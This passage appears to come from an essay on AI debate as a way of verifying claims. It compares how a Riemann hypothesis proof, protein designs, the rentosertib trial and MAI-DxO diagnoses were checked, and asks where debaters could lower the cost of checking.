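|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Computation, plus people reading the statement | Certified in a day; fastest full check about 3 minutes | None found |
| Protein designs | Laboratory tests | 322 designs made and tested | 89% did not bind |
| Rentosertib | A clinical trial | 320 patients for 52 weeks each | Unknown until the trial ends |
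| Simulated diagnoses | Purchased test results, then the published diagnosis | About $2,400 per case for MAI-DxO, $3,000 for physicians | MAI-DxO 20%, physicians 80% |

The last column mixes two kinds of error. A design that fails to bind is a bad guess that was caught in the laboratory, while a wrong diagnosis is an error in the verdict itself. A fair comparison would require data on how often the laboratory results about binding were wrong.

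The cases fit the cost argument, since each question can be settled with a finite amount of work. But they are weak support for its claim that this is true of every gap in knowledge, because they are not a random sample. They are prominent results with a recognised way to settle them, so a claim that no computation, search or experiment could settle would not have been included. The speed of the Riemann check is also not typical of mathematics, because Alpöge released the proof in a form that computers could read.

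These cases show that one kind of check cannot always replace another. Running the Riemann proof through more checkers would not show whether a protein binds, and testing more proteins would not show whether rentosertib slows the loss of lung function.

None of these cases involved a judge who used a debate. Even MAI-DxO's panel was a single model working toward one answer, with no opponent who gained from its mistakes. Still, these cases suggest where a debate could save money or work. A full check of the Riemann proof was available for cents, so a debate could have saved almost nothing. A debater who could predict which protein designs would fail might have spared Onava some of its 322 tests, and one who could identify the most informative test might have helped the physicians. Debaters could help a judge find a mistake in the analysis of the rentosertib trial, but the patients would still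 have to take the drug for a year.
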